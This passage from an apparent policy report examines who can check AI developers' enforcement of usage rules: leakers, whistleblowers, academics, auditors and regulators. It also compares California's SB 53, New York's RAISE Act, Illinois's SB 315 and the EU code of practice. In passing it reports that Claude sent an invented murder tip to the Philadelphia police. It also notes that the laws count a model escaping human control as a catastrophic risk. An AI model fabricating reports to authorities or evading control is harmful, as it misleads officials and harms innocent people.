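|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists and leakers | Documents that insiders pass on; the journalists' own tests | Usually high, though leakers choose what to reveal | None |
| Whistleblowers | Their own team's work | They may have a grievance, or shares in the company | None, but they can alert a regulator |
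| Academics | Public material, and data that a company or law gives them | High, unless they depend on the company for data or funding | Little, except through EU law |
| Auditors | Internal records | The company usually chooses and pays them | Only what a law or contract gives them |
| Regulators | Whatever they know to ask for | High, apart from political pressure | Strong |
| Business customers | Their own use of the product | They may benefit from lenient enforcement | Contract terms and the threat of leaving |

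Leaks revealed the reasons behind Meta's decisions, but they arrive unpredictably, and nobody can leak a measurement that the company never made.

Whistleblowers can explain why a manager rejected a ban, but speaking up may end their careers. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after they became public.

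California now protects some of these people under SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on the investigation.

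An employee who discovers that the developer isn't enforcing its rules against a large customer that sends phishing emails has much less protection. Ordinary fraud isn't a catastrophic danger under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law still applies, but it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and a company that ignores its own usage policy isn't necessarily breaking any law. SB 53's definition of a covered employee doesn't mention contractors, who do much of the moderation at platforms. The law also doesn't list journalists among the people an employee may tell.

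Academics have been losing access to platforms for years. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the ads they saw. Facebook cited privacy, while the researchers said Facebook was silencing work that exposed its problems. X ended academic access to its data in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which posts were spreading, and replaced it with one that most news organisations can't use. AI developers have less public data to cut off, because chatbot conversations were never public. Academics can test a model themselves, but they can't see what other people ask it.

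Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, and part of the European Commission's case against X was that it had obstructed researchers. ChatGPT has been subject to the act's strictest rules since August 2026, so researchers may be able to request data from OpenAI too. That data could become a good source of figures on everyday misuse, because the act covers the spread of illegal content and not only catastrophes.

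Regulators can demand data, but they have to know what to ask for. Australia's eSafety Commissioner used a legal notice to get X's staff numbers, while Japan's regulators relied on a search tool that Meta controlled.

Business customers could also do some of the checking. A bank that spends millions on AI could make its contract depend on regular test results and run its own tests every month. It would probably test whether the model leaks the bank's data or insults its clients, since those failures would hurt the bank. It would have no reason to complain if the developer enforced its rules less strictly against large customers, because it is one of them.

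### What the new laws on AI would reveal

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all written rules for the developers of the most advanced models:

| | Timing | Does it cover everyday misuse? | Signals it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only the written restrictions on use | Changes to safety frameworks; severe incidents, mostly to the state |
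| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Only the written restrictions on use | The same, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Only the written restrictions on use | The same, plus whether developers follow their frameworks |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025; voluntary | Only if it amounts to a systemic risk | Changes to frameworks and weakening safeguards, mostly to the EU's AI Office |

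The three American laws define a catastrophic risk the same way. A model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape human control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a chatbot to write phishing emails and stole $2 billion from a million people, that would probably not count, because the gang supervised the model and robbed its victims in many separate incidents.

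Only one requirement in these laws covers everyday misuse. Whenever a developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish the general restrictions on how people may use it. Anyone who saves these lists can see when the developer drops a prohibition. But the developer can also change its usage policy between releases, and none of the three laws requires it to report how common misuse is, what thresholds it uses for taking action, or how many people investigate misuse.

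They are more useful for tracking promises about severe risks. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish its safety framework, follow it, and justify any important change within 30 days. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and noted that it was much narrower than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. These duties presumably don't cover the more ambitious promises that Anthropic and OpenAI keep outside their legal documents.

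In California, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The New York State Senate (2026) bill that rewrote the RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours, as Illinois does. Each report must include the date of the incident, so officials can calculate how long the developer took to notice and report it. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The invented murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify, because it injured nobody and Claude wasn't trying to deceive Anthropic. The public will see only yearly summaries that leave out the companies' names, not the individual reports. These summaries are due from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

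New York's law has no section on audits or whistleblowers, but it lets the office that enforces it consider further reporting requirements. The office could ask developers to report figures regularly, such as the share of test requests about biological weapons that their safeguards block. The figures would probably have to be about severe risks, since the law is meant to address those.

Fines are small in all three states. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and the other two allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. With revenue of $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. By contrast, Taiwan threatened fines that could have wiped out Meta's profits there.

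Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires that auditors see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially followed the law's requirements and explains any important departure. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. An auditor could therefore have given an independent opinion on whether OpenAI broke its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, though perhaps only months later.

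The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars each from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the result, but a harsh auditor may still lose next year's contract. The auditor also measures the company against the company's own framework. If the developer has committed to a classifier that blocks at least 90% of dangerous requests in a fixed test, the auditor can find out whether the rate has fallen, but a developer that has committed only to "appropriate safeguards" can weaken them considerably and still pass. The public gets a redacted copy of the report, and the law guarantees the state only a redacted copy too.

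EU officials get to see more. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs must give the AI Office its full framework within five business days of confirming it, and record how and why it has changed each version. It must review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if its safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective", and list any failures to follow it and the reasons for them. This is very close to a duty to look for enforcement decay, although the developer carries out the review itself.

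The code's safety chapter covers only systemic risks, a broader and vaguer category than California's catastrophic risks. The law firm BCLP explains that signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the act, whose requirements are binding. Meta declined to sign the code.

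### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Measuring misuse needn't be expensive. Suppose a language model labels 100,000 conversations at one cent each and experts recheck 2,000 of them at $10 each. The total is $21,000, which a large developer could easily afford every month. Audits and secure facilities would cost more and could seriously burden a start-up. That is a good reason for the American laws to apply most of their duties only above $500 million in revenue. For a big company, the larger cost is probably acting on what it finds, and doing nothing is harder to explain once it has measured a problem.

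Privacy is a stronger objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and few would want an auditor to read about them. Auditors could read the conversations on the developer's premises, with names removed, and take away only totals. A language model could do most of the reading. Illinois already lets developers require on-site review and restrict copying. Some risk remains, because a conversation can identify a person even without a name. Some business customers also forbid the developer to keep their conversations. The developer could label those conversations as they happen and store only the count, but nobody could check the labels later.

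Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to hide how a classifier works but not how often it fails, because publishing the share of test requests that a safeguard blocks reveals very little about its design. All three American laws let developers redact trade secrets from published documents, but require them to describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret. A company can abuse the right to redact, so someone outside it needs to see the unredacted documents.

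Publishing details can also help abusers. An exact action threshold or a list of test requests would show them what gets through, and a poor result on fraud tests might attract fraudsters to that developer. The definitions can be public while the test requests stay secret, and a developer could report a serious weakness to a regulator at once and to everyone else a few months later, after fixing it. Secrecy protects less than it seems to, though, because determined abusers can open accounts, try different wordings and share what works, as the fraudsters on Meta's platforms did in online forums.
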